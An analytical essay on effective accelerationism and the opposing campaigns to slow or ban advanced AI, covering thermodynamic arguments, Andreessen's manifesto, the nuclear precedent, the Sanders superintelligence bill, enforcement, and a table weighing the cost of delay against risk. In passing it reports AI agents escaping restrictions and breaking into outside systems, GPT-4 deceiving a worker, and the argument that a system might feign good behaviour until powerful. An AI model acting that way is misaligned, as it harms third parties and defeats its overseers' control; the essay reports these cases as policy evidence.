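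A stronger principle, that driven systems maximize the rate at which they produce entropy, would suit Beff better. Garth Paltridge used it to calculate temperatures in the Earth's atmosphere that roughly match the measured ones. But *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), which is sympathetic to the principle, concedes that physicists do not generally accept it, because precise and reproducible experiments are lacking.

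In *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, Ray and Boyd (2025) mathematically tested the claim that physics favors more dissipation. They modeled systems that jump at random between states while an outside force pumps some of the jumps, much as chemical fuel does in a cell. In their steady states, these systems never maximized entropy production and did not generally minimize it, but as densely connected networks grew, their entropy production came close to the minimum. The models cannot show what organisms or economies do, but the result makes it harder to argue that physics plainly favors more dissipation.

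The most thorough reply to e/acc's physics is a post called *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, which finds no error in England's derivation and objects only to how e/acc uses it. One of its examples is a tree on a plot that only radiation can enter or leave. The tree uses sunlight to make sugar, then burns the sugar and gives off heat. Without the tree, the soil would absorb the sunlight and give off about as much heat. Similarly, Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it dissipates roughly as much solar energy, even though it has no life. The post slightly overstates this, since forests absorb more light than sand or snow, but the difference is far too small to explain why life exists.

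The theory also does not apply to the universe as a whole, because it describes systems that receive energy from outside, and as far as anyone knows nothing outside the universe supplies any. Life would also be a poor way to produce entropy, if that were the goal. Throwing nutrients into a black hole would produce far more entropy than feeding them to bacteria. Nearly all the entropy in the observable universe belongs to its outer horizon and to black holes. To match just the stars' contribution, a single bacterium would have to double 223 times, and the colony would then weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

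Beff extends England's theory to companies and markets, which the theory itself does not cover. He supports this with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In Beff's paraphrase, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. Beff concludes that regulation is harmful because it suppresses variety. He is partly right, since economies do improve when people try many things and drop the failures. But fitness in Fisher's sense means leaving more descendants, not benefiting others, and a company can thrive while harming people by dumping its waste in a river. Selection also needs many trials. A city that loses a bad restaurant still has others, but we have only one planet and could not learn from losing it.

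### From "is" to "ought"

Even a sound physics argument would only describe what is likely to happen. David Hume observed that factual premises alone cannot establish what anyone should do, because at least one premise has to concern what is good. Beff's notes go from fact to goal in a single sentence, which states that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into a thermodynamic bias. Émile Torres, a critic of both e/acc and effective altruism, calls this a textbook fallacy in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

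A reader who commented on the notes made the same point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor says the universe wills that she die and return her nutrients to the ecosystem, and spends the appointment explaining nitrogen chemistry. Nobody would take this advice, even if the chemistry is correct.

Some accelerationists answer that values evolve too. They argue that cultures that prize growth will outlast cultures that don't, so people will end up valuing growth. This may be a fair forecast, but it doesn't show that growth is the right thing to value, since slavery and conquest also lasted for thousands of years.

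The more common reply, in line with swarthy's talk of an unstoppable force, is that resistance is futile. If that were literally true, there would be no point in urging anyone to accelerate. Beff also complains in his notes that over-regulation slows progress, which it could not do if resistance were futile.

A weaker version of the argument, which deserves more respect, holds that anyone who slows down will lose to someone who doesn't, so restraint changes only who wins. This claim is about competition between companies and between countries, chiefly the United States and China, and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Whether it is true depends on how many developers would have to agree, whether inspectors could detect cheating, and how much a cheater would gain. Even when an outcome is certain, delaying it can be worthwhile, just as medicine is worth having although everyone eventually dies.

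A charitable reader could set aside the physics and still accept the goal of expanding civilization. Verdon, the man behind the Beff account, explained that the "effective" in effective accelerationism means finding the actions that most increase "the scope and scale of civilization," as Truthdig reports. He measures this by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they use all the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Torres points out that longtermists, the effective altruists who put the far future first, have much the same goal. They favor caution because a civilization that destroys itself cannot expand. Verdon disagrees because he gives AI a "zero or near zero probability" of causing such a catastrophe. His case for speed depends almost entirely on that estimate, and neither Crooks nor England offers any support for it.

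Energy use is also an odd measure of success. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and engineers work hard to get more computation out of each watt. Verdon's company is itself trying to build AI chips that need less energy. He could reply that when computation takes less energy, people use more of it, so total energy use rises anyway, as has often happened. But even then, energy is only an input to the computation, which is the useful part.

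For some adherents, the physics may serve a more personal purpose. In the founders' 2023 conversation with Andreessen, hosted on diyhpl.us, one speaker said they had once believed that the eventual heat death of the universe made everything pointless, and that this way of thinking ended their nihilism. That is a good reason to find the idea consoling, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a model.

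### Andreessen's argument from growth

On October 16, 2023, Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long series of declarations, most of them beginning "We believe." He borrows Nick Land's phrase "techno-capital machine," but his argument doesn't depend on Land's ideas or on thermodynamics. He argues that growth is the source of rising living standards and can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. He also argues that markets discover uses for technology that no planner could foresee. In his view, AI could solve an enormous range of problems, including diseases and car crashes, so slowing it down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder."

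The historical record strongly supports the first premise. Global life expectancy was in the low thirties in 1900 and is now above 70, and few countries have achieved long lives and good schools without growing richer. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) disputes the premise from the perspective of post-growth economics, which rejects rising output as a goal for wealthy countries. It argues that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and that growth remains tied to the use of energy and materials. Efficiency does not solve this, because owners of a more efficient factory tend to produce more instead of using less energy and material.

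An accelerationist can answer much of this by citing the same paper, according to which billions of people still cannot meet their essential needs. Research on income and happiness is also less favorable to the post-growth view than it used to be, because happiness seems to keep rising with income for most people, though each extra dollar adds less. Andreessen adds that Americans emit less carbon per head than they did a century ago. That is true, but the population has roughly tripled since then, and total emissions, which are what affect the climate, have more than doubled.

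Andreessen's ambitions for energy run into a harder limit. He wants to raise everyone to the energy use of rich countries, and then multiply it by 1,000. At the American level of roughly 9 kilowatts per person, 8 billion people would use about 72 terawatts, or 72,000 terawatts after the multiplication. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so generating that much with fission or fusion would warm the planet by tens of degrees even without carbon dioxide emissions. Most of the growth would have to happen in space, which Andreessen hopes people will settle. Clean energy therefore can't keep growth on Earth going forever, though this doesn't refute the case for more growth now.

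Most economists would accept a modest version of the claim about technology. A workshop gains less from its tenth identical machine than from its first, so lasting growth in output per person needs better methods. But it doesn't follow that every technology should be developed at the same speed. Seat belts, water treatment and the methods researchers use to check whether an AI model is safe are all technologies too.

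Andreessen's case for markets relies on Friedrich Hayek, who, much like Land, saw prices as carriers of knowledge that no single person has. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less, without anyone explaining the shortage to them. Beff uses the language of control theory to argue similarly that officials work from simple models of a chaotic system, that their information becomes less accurate as it moves up the hierarchy, and that a corrupt person at the top can ruin everything below. These are good arguments against officials trying to decide in advance which uses of AI will be valuable.

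The argument is weaker against rules that limit a particular harm. Prices leave out harm to anyone other than the buyer and seller, which economists call an externality. Drivers and oil companies did not pay for the damage that leaded gasoline did to children's brains, and governments could ban it without modeling the whole economy. AI has already caused this kind of harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI trained them. The victims in such cases are often not customers, so they cannot discipline bad sellers in the way Andreessen expects customers to.

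Accelerationists can reply that courts already make companies pay for the damage they do, and that companies are careful because they might have to pay. This works well when the damage is modest, the victims can show who caused it, and the company can afford to compensate them. A catastrophe could meet none of those conditions. Accelerationists can also reply that governments fail as often as markets do, which is sometimes true and has to be argued case by case.

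Andreessen's own list of successes supports markets less clearly than he suggests. He credits technology with ending starvation through the Green Revolution and isolation through the internet. The Rockefeller Foundation and several governments paid for much of the research behind the Green Revolution, and the US Defense Department funded the network that became the internet. Markets then spread both widely, which suggests that these funders and markets complemented each other more than they competed.

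He also argues that most of the gains go to the public. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in a 2004 study of the American economy since the Second World War that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. But this figure is an average, and it shows little about how the other 98 percent is divided among rich and poor, or about technologies that seriously harm people who never buy them.

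Wages are the harder part of the question. Andreessen argues that productivity pushes pay up and that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Comparative advantage explains why a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because she cannot bill for the hours she spends typing. It ensures that people can gain from trade, but their wages could still be too low to live on. If companies can run as many AI bookkeepers as they like for ten cents an hour, no employer will pay a human much more for the same work, and any advantage people still have will have to be in other work.

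Andreessen offers 300 years of history as proof that wages will rise. Wages did rise over the whole period, but the economic historian Robert Allen found that between 1780 and 1840, most of a lifetime, British output per worker rose by 46 percent while real wages rose by only 12 percent. If wages lagged like this again, O'Neill and colleagues would respond with a wealth tax and a basic income. Andreessen says the wealth that markets create can pay for a social safety net, but he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals." That leaves him without much of an answer if his forecast about wages is wrong.

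The last step, from the value of AI to the harm of slowing it, has merit because people who die waiting for a treatment are less visible than people killed by a bad one, which gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. Calling the delay "murder" doesn't strengthen the argument. Murder requires intent, and if a regulator who delays a useful model is a murderer, then so is a company that releases a model that kills someone. The argument also assumes that all AI must be sped up or slowed down together. A government could speed up medical uses while delaying the most dangerous new models, so it would need to know which delays would lead to which deaths.

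The manifesto's biggest gap is that it doesn't account for irreversible harm. Andreessen writes that change happens only at the margin and that people should test ideas by experience. That is good advice when mistakes are small enough to correct, but precautionary advocates mainly fear one that is too large to correct. Verdon, an accelerationist, replies that stagnation is the greater danger, since a society that stops advancing may lack the means to survive its next crisis. Many of his allies add that the best protection against a dangerous AI is many good ones. This might work against hacking, but it is less convincing for a biological weapon, because a virus can spread much faster than anyone can manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

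### The nuclear precedent

The manifesto's main historical example, nuclear power, is a good one. Andreessen calls the failure to build more reactors perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He writes that President Nixon's Project Independence aimed for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. The United States had 104 operating reactors that year, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity, while coal supplied about half.

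Coal was far more dangerous than nuclear power. Our World in Data, a research group at Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths for every terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. Gas causes about 3 and nuclear power about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. In 2013, Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, both then at NASA, estimated that nuclear power had already prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. A later study led by Lucas Henneman attributed 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to pollution from coal plants. More reactors would have saved many of those people, so a rule that counts only the dangers of the new technology can cause a great many deaths.

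Andreessen's account of who was to blame is less convincing. He claims that the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, but historians usually trace it to West German environmental law of the early 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern. In the United States, utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates had risen, and construction was running over budget. Tighter safety rules also raised costs, especially after the accident, but MIT researchers found in 2020 that the rules accounted for only part of the increase. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, and poor management and inexperienced suppliers were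 major reasons.

France is an even more awkward case for Andreessen, because central planners there produced the best example of the rapid nuclear construction he wanted. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government committed to nuclear power, and a state-owned utility built more than 50 reactors in about two decades, mostly to a few standard designs. The reactors came to supply around 70 percent of the country's electricity.

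The low death rate does not show that the safety rules were unnecessary either, because most reactors ran under them. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had a dangerous design and no proper containment building, and its explosion forced about 350,000 people from their homes. Even a reactor accident that bad stays in one region, whereas people can copy an AI model onto a laptop if its weights are public. By the time Andreessen wrote, engineers could also calculate the risk of reactors from more than half a century of operating records, but the makers of a new frontier model have nothing similar. The precedent is a strong reason to take into account the harm that delay can do, but it does not indicate how large the risk of AI is.

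### Whether AI may replace humanity

The accelerationists disagree with one another most about whether machines might succeed humans and whether that would be bad. In his notes, Beff declines to favor biological life, and he also writes that staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" would hold intelligence back. He expects later generations to see attachment to that form much as people now see the belief that the Sun goes around the Earth. He argues that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared what might branch off from it.

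The problem with that last argument is that evolution was good for the descendants, but most of the species they replaced are extinct. An ape that foresaw humanity would have had reason to worry, even if humans are glad that no ape stopped them from evolving.

Some critics read the notes literally. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concludes that, for anyone who takes AI seriously, the aim of e/acc is "to accelerate the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines." It adds that most people who use the label are not so explicit or clear-minded, and use it to signal optimism, loyalty to the technology industry and dislike of effective altruists. This distinction seems fair, since people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles have not necessarily read the passage about leaving the human form behind.

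Verdon's defenders regard the charge as a smear. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one of them complains that critics equate accepting non-biological minds with accepting an AI that kills everyone. The defender says Verdon does not expect that outcome, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less than a world with more. That is a reason not to want the outcome, but a poor reason to think it won't happen. The physics argument infers that an outcome is good because it is likely, and here he seems to make the reverse inference. To support the prediction, Beff's notes claim that unconscious machines would lose to conscious ones in the competition for resources. Nobody has shown that consciousness gives machines this advantage, and even if it did, conscious machines could still replace people.

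Much of the quarrel comes from the vague word "replace." It can mean that people choose to upload their minds or alter their bodies, that machines settle other stars while humans stay at home, or that machines take over the Earth whether people like it or not. The founding texts welcome the first two and never clearly rule out the third. Verdon has said that e/acc aims to minimize the risk "to life itself, as a whole," and a machine civilization could meet that aim even after every human had died. Studio Dirt finds the same breadth in the movement's manifesto, which calls for stewardship of both human consciousness and whatever other kinds might emerge. But e/acc's writers have also called for population growth, human flourishing and the spread of humanity beyond the Earth, which is hard to reconcile with wanting humanity gone.

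Torres notes that leading longtermists, like accelerationists, expect humans to turn into something else. Toby Ord, for example, has written that preserving humanity forever as it is now might waste much of its potential, and Nick Bostrom's worry about machines replacing biological life is that they might not be conscious. In practice, though, longtermists want to be sure of the successors before building them, whereas Verdon would leave the outcome to competition.

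Andreessen rejects replacement outright. He writes that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is," that all the machines work for us, and that people will always be the masters of technology. He wants AI to make human workers more productive, and he thinks the world could easily hold 50 billion people. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) presented the essay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. Their firm reposted the conversation on January 1, 2026, so Andreessen has evidently not backed away from the essay.

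Yet the list of "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto begins with the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, and also includes Nick Land, who expects machines to stop needing us. Listing Land doesn't commit Andreessen to all of Land's opinions, but Andreessen offers little argument for his own belief that people will stay in charge. That was a safe assumption about the steam engine, which could not set its own goals or write its own instructions. Alignment researchers are trying to find out whether it holds for AI that is better than people at nearly everything, and the manifesto lists "existential risk" as one of the names of a campaign of demoralization.

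## Who wants AI slowed, and on what grounds?

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) objects that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." Its signers include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft. People this different would not normally sign the same document, and they oppose the accelerationists for different reasons.

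Some who want AI slowed fear that developers will lose control of a superintelligence. They include the staff of MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute (Max Tegmark's group), as well as people who build AI for a living. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, expects an "existential catastrophe for humanity" if development continues on its present path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Many of them like technology in general but make an exception for this one.

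Others care mainly about harm AI is already doing. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, are suing OpenAI and say its chatbot encouraged him and offered to write his suicide note. Unions and Senator Bernie Sanders worry about jobs, and researchers such as Timnit Gebru worry about discrimination. People in many towns object to data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), to stop construction until Congress passes AI safeguards. He and his House partner, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, wanted to protect workers, the environment and local communities, but their summary of the bill, *Section by Section* (2026), also quotes Elon Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon."

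Religious and populist conservatives share some of these worries and add their own. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) calls them the Skeptics and lists Senator Josh Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox among those who have voiced their concerns. They fear that a small elite will gain enormous power and that AI will damage families, local communities and jobs. Some object on theological grounds. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who now heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called trying to build something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors." A Baptist pastor in South Carolina told his congregation that "AI wants to be God," according to Mint's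 *AI has a god problem*.

Not all of these conservatives want AI slowed. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly." A year later, more than 60 of Trump's allies, many of them pastors, asked him to require testing and government approval of dangerous frontier models before release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The group Humans First organized the letter. Its president, Amy Kremer, says a ham sandwich is more heavily regulated than AI, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, says the same of food trucks.

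### Where their demands meet and part

The Pro-Human Declaration came out of a secret meeting in a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people, none of whom knew who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed the declaration. They want an off-switch on powerful systems, independent oversight, legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. They want companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, as drug makers test drugs. They also want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

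The package combines measures against different dangers, so each group could get what it most wants without making the others any safer. Testing chatbots for harm to troubled teenagers would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking out in July, and a ban on superintelligence would leave every existing chatbot on sale.

The labor federation AFL-CIO endorsed only the declaration's "spirit." Its supplementary statement calls for stronger bargaining rights and warns against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable, because AI cannot replace workers' hands-on knowledge. People who fear superintelligence believe nearly the opposite about what AI will be able to do. Conservatives find the jobs question awkward because of the proposed remedies. Sanders has proposed a public wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which few Republicans could support.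 In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a free-market writer shares almost all of Sanders's fears but is reluctant to call for new regulations.

They disagree most sharply about China. "We're not doomers," Bannon told the Washington conference where he and Sanders both spoke, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Bannon wants even the Chinese researchers in American labs sent home, whereas Sanders's treaty would need Chinese cooperation and probably Chinese inspectors. The alliance is therefore better at blocking laws that would shield the industry than at writing a law to slow it.

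### The argument for a collective limit

The people who fear losing control have the most developed argument for slowing down. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI's capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to control them.
2. Some failures of control could never be undone.
3. Competition prevents any one company from waiting until control catches up.
4. Governments should therefore limit all the companies together.

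Sanders's main evidence that control is lagging is a set of incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had escaped their restrictions, according to his office's release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments run by outside firms and into the real systems of three organizations, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports. A Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test.

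A skeptic can answer that a misconfigured test is an ordinary engineering mistake, which companies can fix and have every reason to, because customers don't want agents that break into other people's computers. The incidents also show only that control failed, not that it is falling further behind. But the same mistake in a test of a 2023 model would have been harmless, because that model could not have hacked anyone. Safeguards therefore have to improve as models do just to keep the danger constant. That makes it plausible that control is falling further behind, though nobody has a good measure of control to compare with the many measures of capability.

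The claim about irreversible failure has a modest and a strong version. The modest one is hard to dispute, since a person who used AI to design a contagious virus and released it could not undo the release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares defend the strong one. They argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods must then work on the first try with a system strong enough to do so. A system that understood this would have reason to behave well until it was that strong.

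Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist and harsh critic of the industry, thinks this is nonsense. He told Woolf that a language model applies statistics to stored data and cannot become an existential risk, except by putting everyone out of work and causing a revolution. But how a model works doesn't settle what it can do, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked the same way. A better objection is that smaller disasters would come first and give people time to react. That might be true if the dangerous system is bad at hiding its aims and people do react. Nobody can establish either condition in advance, so the strong version remains a serious possibility, though its advocates have not shown that it is likely.

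Company leaders' own statements support the premise about competition. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei said much the same about slowing down, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They would not need this condition if their companies felt free to wait. But a conditional promise requires nothing of them until the condition is met, so it is also a convenient excuse for not slowing down.

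Companies do sometimes wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, though they have held back releases rather than research. Precautionary advocates point to older promises to stop. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outran its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar statements in 2025. Sanders's office said in early September 2026 that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honor these promises. OpenAI could respond that it shelved Astra later that month. Competition seems to put strong pressure on firms, which they resist when waiting does them little harm. That pressure is strongest on research, where restraint matters most according to the loss-of-control argument.

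Even if these arguments are right, they show only that a collective limit would be valuable if governments could agree on one. House Speaker Mike Johnson objects that they can't, and that an American moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Under that treaty, signed in 1987, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Bitter rivals can therefore agree on intrusive inspections, but such agreements can also collapse, as this one did after the United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew in 2019.

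The argument also leaves open how strict the limit should be. The modest claim about irreversible harm gives good grounds for mandatory testing, but justifying a permanent ban requires something close to Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

The Future of Life Institute published the first widely read call to slow AI, an open letter, in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Bengio, Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell signed, and Dawn reported more than 30,000 signatures in total. No major lab paused. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter was published. Gebru and three co-authors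 objected that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds and left out exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company heads could sign and keep building AI because the statement didn't ask anyone to stop. It helped make the subject respectable. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

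Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AI development worldwide by treaty. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they argue that developers cannot choose what goals AI systems end up with, because the systems are grown through training instead of designed, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They would outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI and put AI chips under international monitoring, perhaps for anyone who owned more than eight of the best chips of 2024. Countries would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by force. The book was a bestseller, but no government has adopted its program.

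The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 was much shorter and more popular. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed within days, including Hinton, Bengio, Bannon and Prince Harry. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no date and did not cover existing kinds of AI. Nothing binding followed at first, but the demand reappeared almost word for word in the Pro-Human Declaration.

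Sanders and Casar then announced a bill containing a ban on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's approval to deploy an advanced system. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The department would also work with the State Department on treaties to extend the ban abroad.

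The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence. The first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale arguably met that test. By September 23, a system had to exceed human abilities across most domains, according to the release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also included any system capable of disempowering humanity.

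The narrower definition matters less than it seems, because the bill also bans "precursor" traits. These include helping to design biological weapons and deceiving humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a freelance worker that it was visually impaired to get the worker to solve a captcha. A strict reading of the deception clause could cover almost any capable chatbot. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, so regulators would have to read it less strictly, and the law's reach would depend on how they interpret it.

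Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Steinhauser praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach." Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice lower prices and medical breakthroughs (ITIF, 2026). The bill had little chance of passing the Republican Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 if it hasn't passed by then.

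### Who would enforce a ban?

After the October 2025 statement, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, pressed its supporters on how a ban would be enforced and how much power it would concentrate. These are the right questions to ask about a two-line demand, because someone would have to decide what counts as superintelligence and when scientists agree, and someone would have to stop people who ignore those decisions.

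Supporters usually say that enforcement could rely on chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips. One company in Taiwan manufactures most of the best ones, using machines available only from one Dutch company. The data centers can use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors would therefore watch a limited number of large sites and leave ordinary computers alone.

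That answer is good for the next few years but weaker after that, because China is building its own chip industry and better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares set their threshold so low and want to outlaw some research papers. An accelerationist can fairly object that a ban that starts with a few giant data centers would have to restrict more ordinary science every year to keep working.

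Supporters are vaguer about who would end the ban. They compare lifting it to drug approval, where a maker must convince a regulator that a product is safe. But a drug regulator can review trials in a few thousand patients, and nobody has proposed an equivalent trial for a superintelligence. The "broad scientific consensus" needed to lift the ban might never form, and some signers would be content with a permanent ban.

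On concentrated power, accelerationists have feared since Bayeslord read Nick Bostrom that safety would become the excuse for a world government. Precautionary advocates respond that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power than any inspector. They add that the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without coming to rule anyone. That is true, but the nuclear powers kept their own weapons. A ban that exempted government laboratories would give a few states the monopoly that both sides say they fear, so supporters of a ban need to insist that it bind governments too.

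### Researchers who reject both camps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both camps overestimate how suddenly AI will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and the adoption of those products. A new method can appear suddenly, but hospitals, courts and factories change slowly, partly because mistakes there have serious consequences and partly because organizations have to rearrange their work. Electric motors took about 40 years to raise factory productivity because owners first had to redesign their factories.

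Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that humans could control a superintelligence only by giving it the right values. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change the world, which they say people can withhold from a very intelligent system. Companies already limit what software can access, monitor it, and require human approval for important steps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

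So they oppose restricting who may build powerful AI. They think such restrictions are hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave society fragile if one dangerous model gets out. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening whatever an attacker would target, for example by patching software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They share accelerationists' opposition to a ban, but they also support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which most accelerationists in Washington have resisted.

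The events of 2026 partly support this view and partly count against it. The July breakout was a failure of access limits and monitoring, and Narayanan and Kapoor would tell companies to invest in both. But slow adoption protected nobody, because the agents were not yet a product. AI companies are also the fastest adopters of their own technology. If AI's main early effect is to speed up AI research, slow adoption by hospitals and factories will not hold that research back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to hit bottlenecks of its own, since experiments take time and useful knowledge often comes only from real-world deployment.

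## Can the cost of delay be weighed against the risk of haste?

Accelerationists argue that delaying AI costs lives, and many precautionary advocates argue that rushing it could cost everyone's. Both claims can go into the same calculation. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Suppose AI would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived but might kill everyone instead, and suppose only people now alive count. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives, while each percentage point of extinction risk costs 80 million on average. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. (The exact figure is slightly lower, since an AI that killed everyone would not have saved the 60 million.)

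### How the break-even point moves

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Loss from a year's delay | Loss if everyone dies | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths | 60 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.075 points |
| 800 billion future people also count | 60 million lives | 808 billion lives | 0.007 points |
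| Life-years count, and AI adds ten years to each life | 600 million life-years | 400 billion life-years | 0.15 points |
| Life-years count, and AI stops aging | 84 billion life-years | 11.2 trillion life-years | 0.75 points |

The life-year rows assume that the average person has about 40 years left without AI. The last row uses 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Counting lives and counting life-years lead to the same answer in that case because an 80-year-old and a child would have equally long to live. If AI cures only some diseases, the people who die during a delay lose far fewer years than a child would lose in a catastrophe.

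The case for delay depends at least as much on how fast the risk falls as on how high it is, and the table does not show whether a year's delay would lower the risk at all. If it wouldn't, the delay is a pure loss, whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous and that nobody can make it safer may have a reason never to build it, but has no reason to build it a year later. If the risk instead starts at 10 percent and safety researchers cut it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 1 percentage point, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81, so waiting stops being worthwhile after three or four years.

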